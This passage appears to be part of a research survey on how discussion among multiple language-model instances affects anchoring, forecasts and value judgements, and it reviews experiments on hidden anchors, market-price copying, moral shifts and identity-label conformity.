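Some research on model groups uses "anchor" for something that nobody planted. In the jury simulation *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), it means a position that an agent has already taken in character. In the theoretical paper *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (2026), it means holding to one's own preferred outcome, which slows agreement but can improve the decision in the long run. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), it means the model's own prior belief, and this use is the easiest to confuse with a planted number.

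Pokharel and Dantu had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. Each copy gave probabilities for its top five candidates, then revised them over five rounds after reading one other copy's answer. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 60% to 93%, higher than any copy had put it at the start. Averaging can't explain that rise, because it would have kept every probability within the range of the first answers.

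To explain such cases, they added a second pull to the averaging rule:

new answer = current answer + α × (other copy's answer − current answer) + β × (hidden anchor − current answer)

The hidden anchor is the belief towards which a copy keeps moving, whatever the other copies answer. If both copies answer 60%, the hidden anchor is 95% and β is 0.34, the next answer is about 72%, even though neither copy has argued for a higher figure.

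Nobody can observe this hidden belief, so Pokharel and Dantu estimated it from how the answers changed, then tested whether the estimates predicted a run left out of the estimation. For Llama, the formula explained 44% of the variation in the changes between rounds, compared with about 5% for DeGroot or Friedkin–Johnsen. For Qwen3-32B it did no better than the simpler models, and for gpt-oss-20b it did much worse. The probability of the right diagnosis rose more than 10 percentage points above its starting range in 77% of Llama's runs and in about a quarter of the other models' runs. Llama was still the least accurate of the three, with the right final diagnosis in 43% of runs, so a strong prior belief is not necessarily correct.

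The experiment also had no control in which models were asked the same question again without debate, so "hidden anchor" may only describe the kind of drift that Dhayalkar found in models that had no other participant's responses to read.

The formula shows what could happen if a planted number kept pulling on the instance that had read it. If that instance is drawn back towards 160 in every round, while the other two have no firm estimate of their own and just average what they read, the whole group ends at 160, because nothing pulls it towards another value. If the other two are drawn just as strongly towards 100, the group's average settles at 120. A single anchored instance therefore distorts the group's answer most on questions about which the others have little information.

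If everyone in a group saw the planted number, the group could overcome its influence only if the members' own knowledge moved their estimates back towards 100. They would then improve without an unaffected member to correct them, but each might have improved just as much if asked again alone.

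## Probability judgements compared with factual questions

An instance that has not seen a planted number can correct another instance's anchored answer to a factual question if it remembers or can calculate the true figure. This is rarely possible with forecasts. If one instance gives a bill a 30% chance of becoming law this year and another gives it 50%, neither can look up the right probability, and the final vote will not settle which was right. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a benchmark of football predictions, all 28 combinations of model and settings picked Portugal to win its World Cup group, but Colombia won it. The models may have shared a mistake, or Portugal may have been a sensible pick that happened not to win the group.

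Instances can still check the premises of a forecast. If one instance has misread the deadline or relied on an old poll, another can point this out. It is much harder to show that a forecast of 50% should have been 40%, which is the kind of shift an irrelevant number would cause.

Another participant's forecast can also be evidence itself. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each then reads a different report that justifies raising the forecast to 70%. Each report multiplies the odds by 7/3, so if the reports are independent, together they justify odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. After comparing forecasts, both forecasters should go above 70%. If they had read the same report, both should stay at 70%. Copies with identical prompts are close to the second case, so agreement among them should hardly change their forecasts. And if one copy has raised its forecast because of an irrelevant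 number, the others cannot tell that from the forecast alone.

A model can be unsure whether an event will happen and still be sure of its probability, as with a coin toss. So although less confident models shift more towards anchors, forecasts are not necessarily easier to move than known facts. None of the experiments on discussing forecasts introduced an irrelevant number, so they provide only indirect evidence about anchoring.

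### A test on 202 tournament questions

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested discussion on all 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's AI forecasting tournament in the second quarter of 2025. It used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ended before the questions appeared.

Each group had three members. Each member made a forecast alone, read the other two members' forecasts and reasoning, and then made a second forecast. The prompt included an instruction not to feel obliged to change the first forecast. The group's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, both before and after the exchange.

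The experiment had a two-by-two design. A group contained either one instance of each model or three copies of the same model, and its members either all read the same three pieces of background information or each read a different one. Gemini prepared the pieces by condensing comments from Metaculus. One question was whether new US unemployment claims would exceed 220,000 in a particular week in June. The first piece reported that claims had recently reached 247,000, the second covered layoffs and weak hiring, and the third listed the states where claims had changed most.

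| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, so always answering 50% scores 0.693. The fall from 0.501 to 0.481 is equivalent to raising the typical probability on the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%.

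Pooling cannot explain this gain, because the score before discussion was already based on the median of three forecasts. A second attempt might explain it, since the experiment had no control in which the models were asked again without discussion. However, the copies also made a second attempt, and their forecasts did not improve.

Schneider and Schramm ran four main tests without correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, giving 0.0125, and the p-value of 0.017 is above that. Brier scores showed the same pattern. For mixed groups with shared information, the score fell from 0.162 to 0.153, with a p-value of 0.014, which is also slightly above the corrected threshold.

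Testing the claim that mixing models matters also requires a direct comparison between mixed groups and copies. With shared information, their changes in log loss differed by 0.040. This supports the claim, because the published figures imply that the difference is about 2.5 times its standard error if the two sets of results are treated as independent. With divided information, the difference was 0.030, only about 1.1 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

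For copies with shared information, the 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 0.007 to a worsening of about 0.047, so they probably did not gain as much as the mixed groups did. With divided information, the interval is too wide to rule out such a gain. Most of the worsening came from copies of Gemini, whose log loss rose by about 0.05 in both conditions, but each model's copies forecast only 67 or 68 questions.

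Schneider and Schramm found no significant differences between forecasts made without discussion when models had all, some or none of the background information. They suggest that the summaries may have lost important details or made the models overconfident. However, the test was imprecise. In the data for mixed groups, full information lowered log loss by an estimated 0.038, almost twice the effect of discussion, but the standard error was 0.039.

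If the information divided among members was of little use, they had little to gain by pooling it, so the experiment could not show whether discussion helps by spreading knowledge.

### Giving copies different documents

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested this idea with 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and up to 30 documents for each. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini all read the half of the documents that a search formula ranked as most relevant. The researchers divided the other half among the copies, so each had documents the others lacked. After forecasting alone, the copies exchanged forecasts and reasons and forecast again. The final answer was an average that gave more weight to forecasts further from 50%.

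| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Divided documents, no discussion | 0.206 |
| Divided documents, one exchange | 0.178 |
| Divided documents, two exchanges | 0.196 |
| Divided documents, one exchange without reasons | 0.211 |
| All documents shared, one exchange | 0.193 |

One exchange lowered the Brier score by 0.028, but only when the copies gave reasons. Copies that exchanged forecasts without reasons also had a second attempt and did slightly worse than with no discussion, so a second attempt alone probably does not explain the gain. Most likely, the copies that gave reasons shared facts from documents the others had not read. If so, the gain required both new information and discussion, because the copies could learn about each other's private documents only through the exchange.

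It is less clear how much of the gain depended on dividing the documents. Li and colleagues conclude that most of it disappears when every copy reads everything, but they do not report the score needed to show this, which is the score for copies that read all the documents and did not talk. If that score were 0.206, discussion would have improved it by 0.013 even without private documents, but if it were 0.193, discussion would have added nothing.

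Repeated runs weaken the contrast further. Over three runs with the same model, the full procedure averaged 0.189, not 0.178, with a standard deviation of 0.009. That average is very close to the 0.193 for shared documents, for which the paper gives no repeated runs. Discussion with divided documents still improved the average score in the repeated runs, from 0.208 to 0.189 for GPT-5.4-mini, from 0.184 to 0.163 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 0.209 to 0.204 for Llama 4 Scout.

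As in Schneider and Schramm's experiment, more information did not always produce better forecasts. A single instance of GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.201 without any documents and 0.216 when it read all of them and reasoned step by step.

Some of the questions were also about facts that were already public. One asked whether investors had committed more than $1.8 billion to a public sale by MegaETH, a cryptocurrency project. One copy had found reports of heavy demand and gave this a probability of 86%. The other two had found a reported total of $1.39 billion and answered 12% and 3%. After the exchange, the first copy cited that total and lowered its estimate to 11%. Li and colleagues had tried to exclude documents published after a question had resolved, but one copy cited a market page showing that this question had already resolved to "No".

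This is a good example of discussion correcting an error, but the copy changed its answer because of a figure it could check. We can infer little from it about what happens when participants disagree about an event that is still uncertain.

In another case, discussion strengthened an error that all three copies shared when estimating the probability that Israel would strike Iran by November 30. All three relied on reports of strikes in June and answered 98%, then raised their estimates to at least 99.5% after reading one another's reasons. The question resolved to "No".

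### Market prices as informative anchors

If a prediction market contract pays $1 when an event happens, a price of 70 cents implies a probability of roughly 70%. Traders have money at stake and may have information that a model lacks, so a model that is shown the price should usually move its estimate towards the implied probability.

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave models market prices, news, both or neither, and compared their forecasts on 100 events. They used Prophet Arena, a benchmark that draws its events from the prediction market Kalshi. Forecasts were best on average with both and worst with neither. Forecasts with prices alone were only slightly worse than those with both, but their quality varied more.

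On the full set of 1,367 events, where the models saw both prices and news, the market had a Brier score of 0.187. GPT-5 scored about the same, at 0.184, while Claude Sonnet 4 (0.194) and Llama 4 Scout (0.219) did worse than if they had repeated the market price.

The models generally stayed close to the market but gave less extreme probabilities. Llama 4 Scout, for instance, rarely approached 100% even when the market did. Yang and colleagues made this comparison only for outcomes that occurred, where a lower forecast always scores worse, so it does not show that the less extreme forecasts were worse overall.

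Some models do little more than copy the market price they are given. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The forecasts matched those prices exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying produced good scores but revealed little about the model's own forecasting ability. Newer prices would have been better to copy, because those in the prompts were typically ten days old by the time forecasts were due.

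*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench runs in which the same models answered the same questions with and without the market price. On an index where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and always answering 50% scores about 50, the median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. An anchoring index would probably have shown a very strong pull towards the price, yet on average the models would have done better by following it more closely.

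The best way to test whether a model follows a market price too closely is to compare the weight it gives the price with the weight the price should get. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes how to estimate the second weight by finding the mix of market price and model forecast that best predicts outcomes. For a set of heavily traded markets, the best mix gave the model's forecast about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either the forecast or the price alone. On ForecastBench, where the model system outperformed the market, the price added no useful information.

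Suppose a model would answer 40% without seeing a market price and then sees a price of 70%. If the price should get two thirds of the weight, the best answer is 60%. A model that answers 68% relies on the price too much, and one that answers 45% relies on it too little. The right weight depends on the model and the market, so researchers have to estimate it on one set of questions and test it on another.

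Researchers could also apply the method Jhang used for factual quantities, presenting 70% once as the market price and once as a random number. A shift toward 70% is clearly anchoring only when the number is presented as random, because a market price can be evidence about the probability.

In a related experiment, Jhang asked models to estimate, for 32 everyday decisions, the probability that one of two options was better for the person deciding. Some prompts labelled an option the status quo or the default and stated that the label was random. Others stated that an informed adviser had recommended the option. Formal tests showed no reliable effect of the random labels, but the advice changed the estimates by more than five percentage points in all six setups. Models can therefore distinguish irrelevant cues from informative ones when judging probabilities, at least when the prompt states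 which is which. The experiment does not rule out numerical anchoring, because the labels were not numbers.

### Forecast scores and the pull of a number

Discussion has had similar effects on estimates of factual quantities and on forecasts. Mixed groups of models improved on both the tournament questions and the jars of disks that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues used, while copies of one model with the same information showed no detectable gain on either. Mixed groups also improved slightly on World Cup forecasts, though much of that gain could have been luck. Copies with different documents improved in the experiment by Li and colleagues, which suggests that a group's members need to differ in some way, whether in their training or in the documents they are given.

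The gains look smaller for forecasts. Discussion lowered the squared error on the jars by 16% and log loss on the tournament questions by 4%. These percentages are not comparable because even a perfect forecaster cannot reach a score of zero. If each event in a set has a true probability of 30%, forecasts of 30% have an average Brier score of 0.21, and forecasts of 40% have an average score of 0.22. Removing an error of ten percentage points would therefore improve the score by less than 5%. That improvement would reach twice its standard error only with about 340 such events.

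Direct evidence of anchoring comes mainly from factual questions, such as those that Huang and colleagues used. In a small pilot by Jhang, GPT-4o-mini worked out a percentage for two combined groups after seeing an irrelevant high or low number. When it gave five weighted estimates on a scale of 0 to 100, its answers were 3.3 percentage points higher after the high number than after the low one. But the pilot had only four answers per condition, and the task was closer to arithmetic than to forecasting because the right percentage could be calculated.

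People show anchoring when they make forecasts, as students did when they estimated Helmut Kohl's chance of re-election. Models may behave similarly, but nobody has shown that discussion would reduce the effect.

Forecast scores can improve even when anchoring does not decrease. Suppose that some instances see an irrelevant 20% and others an irrelevant 80% before forecasting events that happen 70% of the time. They answer 40% after the low number and 60% after the high one, giving an anchoring index of 0.33 and an average Brier score of 0.26. After a discussion, they answer 60% and 80%. The Brier score improves to 0.22 because the forecasts are now closer to 70%, but the index is still 0.33. Researchers can calculate the index before they know the outcomes.

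## Value judgements, where no correct answer is known

Value judgements can't be checked against later events, as forecasts can. If three instances propose spending $40 million on saving seabirds before a discussion and $60 million after it, the figures don't show whether the discussion corrected their answer or biased it. The instances may have noticed an argument they had overlooked, or drifted towards the first speaker's proposal.

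### Tests that need no right answer

Researchers can still check whether an answer depends on things that should make no difference to it, such as:

- an irrelevant number that appears before the question
- the wording, for instance whether the question presents a statement or its negation
- the order in which the participants speak.

If a discussion makes answers depend less on anchors and other irrelevant influences, it has removed some bias, whatever the best answer may be. Researchers can also test stability on reflection by checking whether an instance keeps its new view when it reconsiders the question alone.

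Answers should also change when relevant details change, because a model that always answers "spend nothing" would pass a test that varies only irrelevant ones. A group should probably offer more to save 50,000 birds than to save 50, and a strong argument should change its answer more than a weak one. Checking whether answers stay the same on reflection is the least conclusive test, because a model that never revises its answers would also pass.

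### Groups that accept more harm

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of a moral view that shifts in discussion. The study gave GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ dilemmas in which somebody breaks a moral rule to achieve a better overall outcome. The models rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 7. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on everybody's welfare, would give high ratings. Each model answered either alone or in a group of two or three copies, which talked for six rounds and then gave private ratings.

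Groups gave higher ratings on personal dilemmas, in which someone harms a victim directly, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. The odds of a rating at or above any point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in a group as alone. If a lone model rated an act at 4 or more 30% of the time, a group would do so about 44% of the time. Ratings did not detectably change on impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

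Pairs and groups of three shifted by similar amounts overall. Estimated separately for each model, the odds ratio ranged from about 1.8 for GPT-4.1, whose pairs showed no reliable shift, to 5.2 for Gemma 3.

Groups of people show a similar shift. According to Keshmirian and colleagues, a recent study attributes the shift in people entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences. The groups did not give less weight to moral rules and were no more willing to act. The same questionnaire gave a roughly similar result for the six models combined, but individual models differed. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when that brought the best outcome, while Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable even to some choices with bad overall outcomes. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that some models shift by giving less weight to rules and others by becoming more impartial between people.

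The evidence for these routes is much weaker than the evidence for the shift. The combined result and the one for GPT-4.1 only just reached statistical significance, with p-values of 0.045 and 0.049. According to the text, groups became more impartial on a second questionnaire, but in the table impartiality fell in five of the six models. In that table, impartiality and willingness to harm one person to benefit others moved in opposite directions in every model, so "more utilitarian" describes only part of what changed. Neither change was reliable in Qwen3.

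### A bias made by the group or a considered revision

Discussion may have corrected the models' first reactions. A text classifier labelled disgust as the main emotion in 39% of the arguments that models wrote alone and in 19% of those they wrote in groups. If disgust is a poor guide to what a person in a terrible situation should do, less of it could mean better judgement. But expressions of approval, as measured by another classifier, rose from 12% to 33%, and some of that may be politeness towards the other speakers.

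One printed transcript could support either reading. In its wartime dilemma, an enemy doctor plans to perform fatal experiments on a parent's two children, but will spare one if the parent hands over the other. The first instance rates handing over a child at 2. The second points out that the parent acts under coercion and answers 3. The ratings rise to 5 within four messages and later to 6, and the two instances' final private ratings are 7 and 6.

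The opening rating of 2 seems to reflect horror at the situation more than a judgement of the parent, who can save one child or neither. A higher rating therefore seems defensible. But most of the arguments appear by the fourth message. The later messages largely repeat them and add praise for the parent's "moral resilience", while the ratings keep rising. Neither instance makes a sustained case for a lower rating.

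The comparison with lone models doesn't show which reading is right. Each lone model was asked only once, although Hao and colleagues found that models can change many of their answers when they reconsider without discussion. The group prompt also set consensus as the goal and invited instances to adjust their opinions, while the prompt for lone models did neither. The private ratings are a weak test of reflection because each instance still had the whole discussion in its context.

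The shift varied between models on a separate set of dilemmas, which distinguished harmful acts from harmful failures to act. Groups of Qwen3 and QwQ became more accepting of harmful acts, while groups of Qwen2.5 became less accepting of them. Groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less accepting of harmful failures to act. A general move towards judging by outcomes should have raised all of these acceptability ratings. However, the acts and omissions came from different stories, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of wording.

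A better test would give the arguments, without the ratings, to an instance that took no part in the discussion. If the arguments justify a higher rating, that instance should also give one, whatever order the messages come in.

### Opinions that hardly move

Discussion had much less effect in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, in which Qian used 50 opinion questions from international surveys. One asked whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Qian formed three kinds of group:

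- three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra
- three different GPT-5.6 models
- GPT-5.6 Terra with two open models from other developers, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

Every member first answered alone. Two or three members then replied to one another, with an instruction before each reply to be friendly, neutral or hostile. A friendly member looked for common ground, while a hostile one tested every position and avoided agreeing without a good reason. Qian measured the agreement members reported, the agreement an outside model found in their text, changes of answer after each reply, changes in the probabilities behind the answers, and the difference between first and last answers.

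Tone greatly affected how often members reported strong agreement. They did so in 71–96% of friendly replies and 10–19% of hostile ones, and the text of the replies mostly matched these reports. Hostile copies usually shifted only to qualified agreement, while members of mixed groups more often expressed qualified disagreement. Yet the final choice matched the initial one in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons, depending on the kind and size of group.

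Even deliberate opposition had little effect on which option a model chose. Qian secretly instructed one member of a mixed pair to argue against the other's conclusion. The other member's reports of strong agreement fell from 50% to 6%, but it changed its option only 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% without forced disagreement.

Stability on this scale could mean that the members had considered their opinions well or that they were stubborn. They also often had little to argue about, since they reported strong agreement in 65–92% of replies even without a tone instruction. Qian doesn't count either changing or keeping an opinion as an error.

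When members did change their minds, they had usually conceded a point. In one case, a member had not considered how people ordinarily read the survey question until another member explained it. Such changes look like considered revisions. Qian suggests that they are rare because all the members have the same prompt and similar knowledge.

### The effect of having already answered

Another reason for the stability may be that a model's stated opinion acts rather like an anchor for its later ones. Qian measured the probability that models gave to the option they eventually chose. For Qwen3.8-27B, it averaged 46% before the model answered and 93% once the answer was in its context. For Inkling, it rose from 78% to 99%. Qian took these measurements with reasoning switched off, so part of the increase may come from the reasoning that had produced the written answer.

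A much larger experiment on moral questions fits this explanation. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decide who was at fault in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. They chose disputes on which human commenters had disagreed most. In some debates each of the two models gave a verdict before reading the other's, and in others they spoke in turn.

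When GPT-4.1 and Gemini gave their opening verdicts independently, they disagreed on 46% of the disputes. Gemini then changed its verdict in almost 90% of those disputes, and GPT-4.1 in about 1%. So when they came to agree, it was mostly because Gemini had accepted GPT-4.1's opinion. GPT-4.1 found the person telling the story blameless in 85% of its opening verdicts, so its leniency would have carried over to many of the joint verdicts.

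When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1's verdicts depended strongly on the ones it had already read. Once it had given a verdict of its own, however, it tended to keep it. Joint verdicts that change with the speaking order fail one of the tests for value judgements, even though nobody knows which verdict is right.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also compared the values that the models cited, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. The overlap between the two models' cited values grew by 30–60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, but by only 6–17% in debates where the models never agreed. The larger increase may mean that one model accepted the other's reasons, or only that it adopted the other's vocabulary along with its verdict.

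### Default stance, agreeableness and the first speaker

A shift after discussion may have little to do with the discussion. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated several causes by assigning opinions to pairs of copies and tracking them through five rounds. The opinions ran from −2 for strong disagreement with a statement to +2 for strong agreement. There were 12 topics, including vaccination, free will and whether pizza is better than sushi. Leaving out the way each effect fades over time, their formula for the expected change in an opinion is

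a × (other's opinion − own opinion) + b × (default stance − own opinion) + c × (2 − own opinion) + d × (first speaker's opening opinion − own opinion)

The four terms represent the other participant's influence, the model's pull towards the opinion it acquired in training, its tendency to agree with any statement, and its pull towards the opening speaker's stance. The last term applies only to the second speaker.

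For example, suppose that both copies start at −2 on whether climate change is an important issue. Neither the other participant's stance nor the opening stance would move them, since both are −2. If the default stance is 1.5, b is 0.3 and c is zero, each copy still rises by 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05 in the first round. An observer might wrongly conclude that the arguments persuaded them.

Brockers and colleagues fitted this formula to six models using Bayesian statistics. The default stance explained most of the change in opinion, and the other participant's influence usually came second. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the other participant's influence was at least as strong as the default, though these two models changed their opinions least overall.

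The tendency to agree was strong in Llama-3.1-8B, close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, and negative in Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing a model's ratings of a statement and its negation directly tests the effect of wording, because a consistent model that rates a statement at +1 should rate its negation at −1. Pairs of DolphinMixtral instances, a model trained to be less restricted in its opinions, leaned towards agreement both with the claim that Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky and with the claim that he is not.

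The paper calls the pull towards the first speaker's stance "anchoring". It was slightly negative in every model except DolphinMixtral and was a weak predictor of changes of opinion. This doesn't contradict the effects of speaking order on the Reddit disputes, where a later speaker often hadn't yet reached a verdict. Here both copies began with an assigned opinion, and the formula counted the first speaker's current opinion separately. The result is also not evidence about planted numbers.

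Default stances help explain why Qian's groups hardly moved, since their members started from their own opinions. These stances cannot explain the utilitarian shift in the same way, because the copies in that experiment also had no assigned positions but still moved away from the ratings they gave alone.

### Splitting the money

A question about how to divide money is the closest these experiments come to a numerical value judgement. *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025) simulated groups of 18 copies of Llama 3 70B or Mistral 7B. Each copy began with the opinion that the first of two competing items should receive all, some or none of the available money. Over 90 rounds, randomly chosen pairs read each other's opinions and then stated their own again in free text.

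With neutral names such as "Thing A", groups of Llama 3 ended up as follows:

| Starting opinions | Full funding at the end | Partial funding at the end | No funding at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third for each option | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Half full, half none | 3% | 82% | 16% |
| 16 of 18 full, one partial, one none | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The copies usually looked for a midpoint between their own figure and the other one, and justified it as balanced or fair. The last row shows that two dissenters were enough to remove nearly all support for full funding. It doesn't show how much money the item lost, because "partial" covers everything between 0% and 100%.

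The copies also leaned towards caution. Those that had proposed no money tended to keep to that, and many copies of Mistral declined to name an amount. When the starting opinions were split into equal thirds, 91% of Mistral's final opinions counted as no funding, mostly because of these refusals.

Ethical objections appeared when the item was "destructive bombs". When opinions were initially split evenly between full and no funding, 62% of Llama's final opinions were for no funding for the bombs, compared with 16% for Thing A. But 35% were still for partial funding of the bombs, because of the tendency to compromise.

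The answer format changed the outcome. When copies had to pick one of three prepared statements, groups that started without a consensus mostly agreed on partial funding, even for bombs, and no final opinion was against funding the bombs. A judgement about weapons should not depend on whether the question is multiple choice, so these discussions fail the wording test badly.

When copies could also see their own two previous opinions, they were more likely to keep them. In the last row of the table, support for full funding would rise from 7% to 28%. Cisneros-Velarde reports no condition in which copies restated their opinions without reading another copy's, so some of the drift towards the middle may have happened even without an exchange of opinions.

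Seeking the midpoint can be a fair way to settle a dispute between people with different interests, so it is not necessarily a bias. Copies of one model, however, have no separate interests to reconcile, and if a planted number has skewed one of the two figures, the midpoint is skewed by half as much.

### Two advocates and a neutral copy

In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) had a model rate its agreement with political and moral statements from −10 to 10. Two other copies then argued for and against each statement, and a separate, neutral copy read the exchange and gave a new rating. In a second version, the copy defending the model's original view argued badly on purpose, with hesitation and faulty logic.

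The team also measured how much ratings varied when the model repeated its answer and how much they shifted when the question was reworded. These are the average results in English, in points on the 21-point scale:

| Model | Standard deviation of repeated answers | Shift after rewording | Shift after a fair debate | Shift after a lopsided debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
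| Mistral Large | 1.30 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.1, large | 0.18 | 0.28 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Llama 3.1, small | 0.09 | 0.34 | 8.82 | 8.91 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 0.09 | 0.62 | 1.72 | 2.57 |
| Jais 13B | 0.00 | 0.09 | 5.56 | 4.78 |

The last two columns are the most useful to compare, because a copy that is weighing reasons should move further when its original view has a poor defender. The Mistral models did, and so did GPT-4 to a lesser extent. The two Llama models moved almost equally far in both cases, which suggests that they were reacting to something other than the quality of the arguments. It may have been the speaking order, since the side that agreed with the statement always spoke last in the printed prompts.

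Rennard and colleagues interpret a small shift as a sign of firmly held bias and a large one as a sign of flexibility. But the small Llama model's answers shifted by nearly nine points after a fair debate, which looks more like a lack of judgement than flexibility. Qwen2-72B's answers shifted less than they normally vary, so the debates may have had no effect on it.

Twenty people also answered 16 of the questions before and after reading fair debates. None changed their rating on abortion. They were easier to persuade about misinformation and deliberately nonsensical statements, such as the claim that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles.

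### Why some judgements shift and others stay put

The moral shifts and the stable opinions are less contradictory than they look, because the experiments measure change differently. A seven-point scale registers a move from 2 to 3, while a choice among fixed options registers no change until a model switches options. In the earlier example of the utilitarian shift, ratings of 4 or more rise from 30% to 44%, which requires as few as 14% of the judgements to cross from below 4 to 4 or above. Qian's groups changed between 3% and 8% of their options.

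Qian also found small changes in how strongly a model agreed with its earlier statement, even when its answer stayed the same. After another member disagreed, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier statement fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Inkling's rating rarely changed. Qwen's change would probably have counted as a shift on a numerical scale.

The prompts and procedures also differed. Keshmirian and colleagues asked for consensus, and in their printed transcript the second speaker had read the first one's rating before giving its own. In Qian's study, members took their positions independently, and the closest thing to an instruction to agree was a friendly tone in some replies. Models may also change their answers more on extreme dilemmas about killing than on survey questions where they already have a settled view.

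Newer models could be more stable, but no experiment has isolated this effect. GPT-4.1 appears in two of the studies, and it held its opinions very firmly in one arrangement and was easily swayed in another. QwQ and Qwen3 reason before answering, yet both shifted on the moral dilemmas, so reasoning alone does not produce stability. Comparing the explanations would require asking the same models the same questions with and without a request for consensus, and with and without independent opening answers.

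### A planted number before a value question

No study seems to have given models an irrelevant number before a value question and measured its effect on their answers before and after a discussion. The most similar experiments involve negotiation. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) studied bargaining games between frontier models and found that final settlements closely followed the initial anchor.

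In these games, the anchor came from the seller's own valuation, so it was partly informative, and the two sides had opposing interests. The same was true of the price negotiations that Takenami and colleagues simulated. There, the buyers' assigned personalities did not detectably change how strongly the seller's anchor affected them.

The funding discussions suggest that if one instance had seen the number and the other had not, they would settle near the midpoint of their proposals. This would make the first instance less anchored and the second more anchored, as averaging does on factual questions.

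A test could use Jhang's comparison between random and sourced numbers. For a value question, the sourced number might be an estimate of what the protection costs, which is a good reason to change an offer. The experimenter should also vary the number of birds at stake. If a discussion removed the effect of the random number but the group then offered the same amount for 50 birds as for 50,000, the group would have become less sensitive to information in general, including information that should affect its offer.

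## Whether better discussion rules or simpler methods remove the bias

A defender of debate can reply that researchers have run these discussions badly, because the instances knew which answer was their own, spoke in an order that favoured one of them, or were told to agree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests similar reasons why judgements became less robust in ChatEval, a system in which instances debate the quality of texts. Forceful speakers may win others over with weak arguments, and an argument that comes up early and often may anchor the rest of the discussion.

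If so, better rules should help. Researchers have tried hiding who gave each answer, adding a critic that lacks the bias, and changing how the chair behaves. None of these experiments included a planted number as an anchor, so they provide only indirect evidence about anchoring. Other remedies involve no discussion and instead change what a single instance reads or writes. Researchers have tested several of these directly on anchors.

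### Hiding who gave which answer

A standard debate prompt tells an instance which earlier answer was its own and which came from others. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested whether the labels themselves matter. They extended the urn model from their earlier work on debate and voting, in which an instance adds a ball for every answer it reads. In the new version, it can add more balls for another participant's answer than for its own.

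Suppose an instance has answered A and reads that another has answered B. In the next round,

probability of switching to B = (balls for B + weight of the other's answer) ÷ total

probability of keeping A = (balls for A + weight of its own answer) ÷ total

Choi and colleagues call the first "conformity" and the second "obstinacy", although conformity counts every switch, including those caused by a good argument. The difference between them has two parts, a difference in belief and a difference in weight. Suppose an instance's starting belief is three balls for A and two for B, and the balls it adds during debate are the weight it gives each answer. If it adds two for each, it keeps A with a probability of 5/9, or 56%. If it adds one for its own answer and three for the other's, the probability drops to 4/9, or 44%, though the arguments are the same.

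The remedy is to list both answers in random order without the labels. Among copies of one model, differences in belief should cancel out on average, so switching and keeping should become equally common. Choi and colleagues tested this with groups of five copies, each reading one other copy's answer. These are the rates on medical exam questions when the two copies had disagreed:

| Model | Switched, with labels | Kept, with labels | Switched, no labels | Kept, no labels |
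|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% | 19% | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 27% | 50% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62% | 38% | 51% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 39% | 39% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 49% | 41% | 48% |

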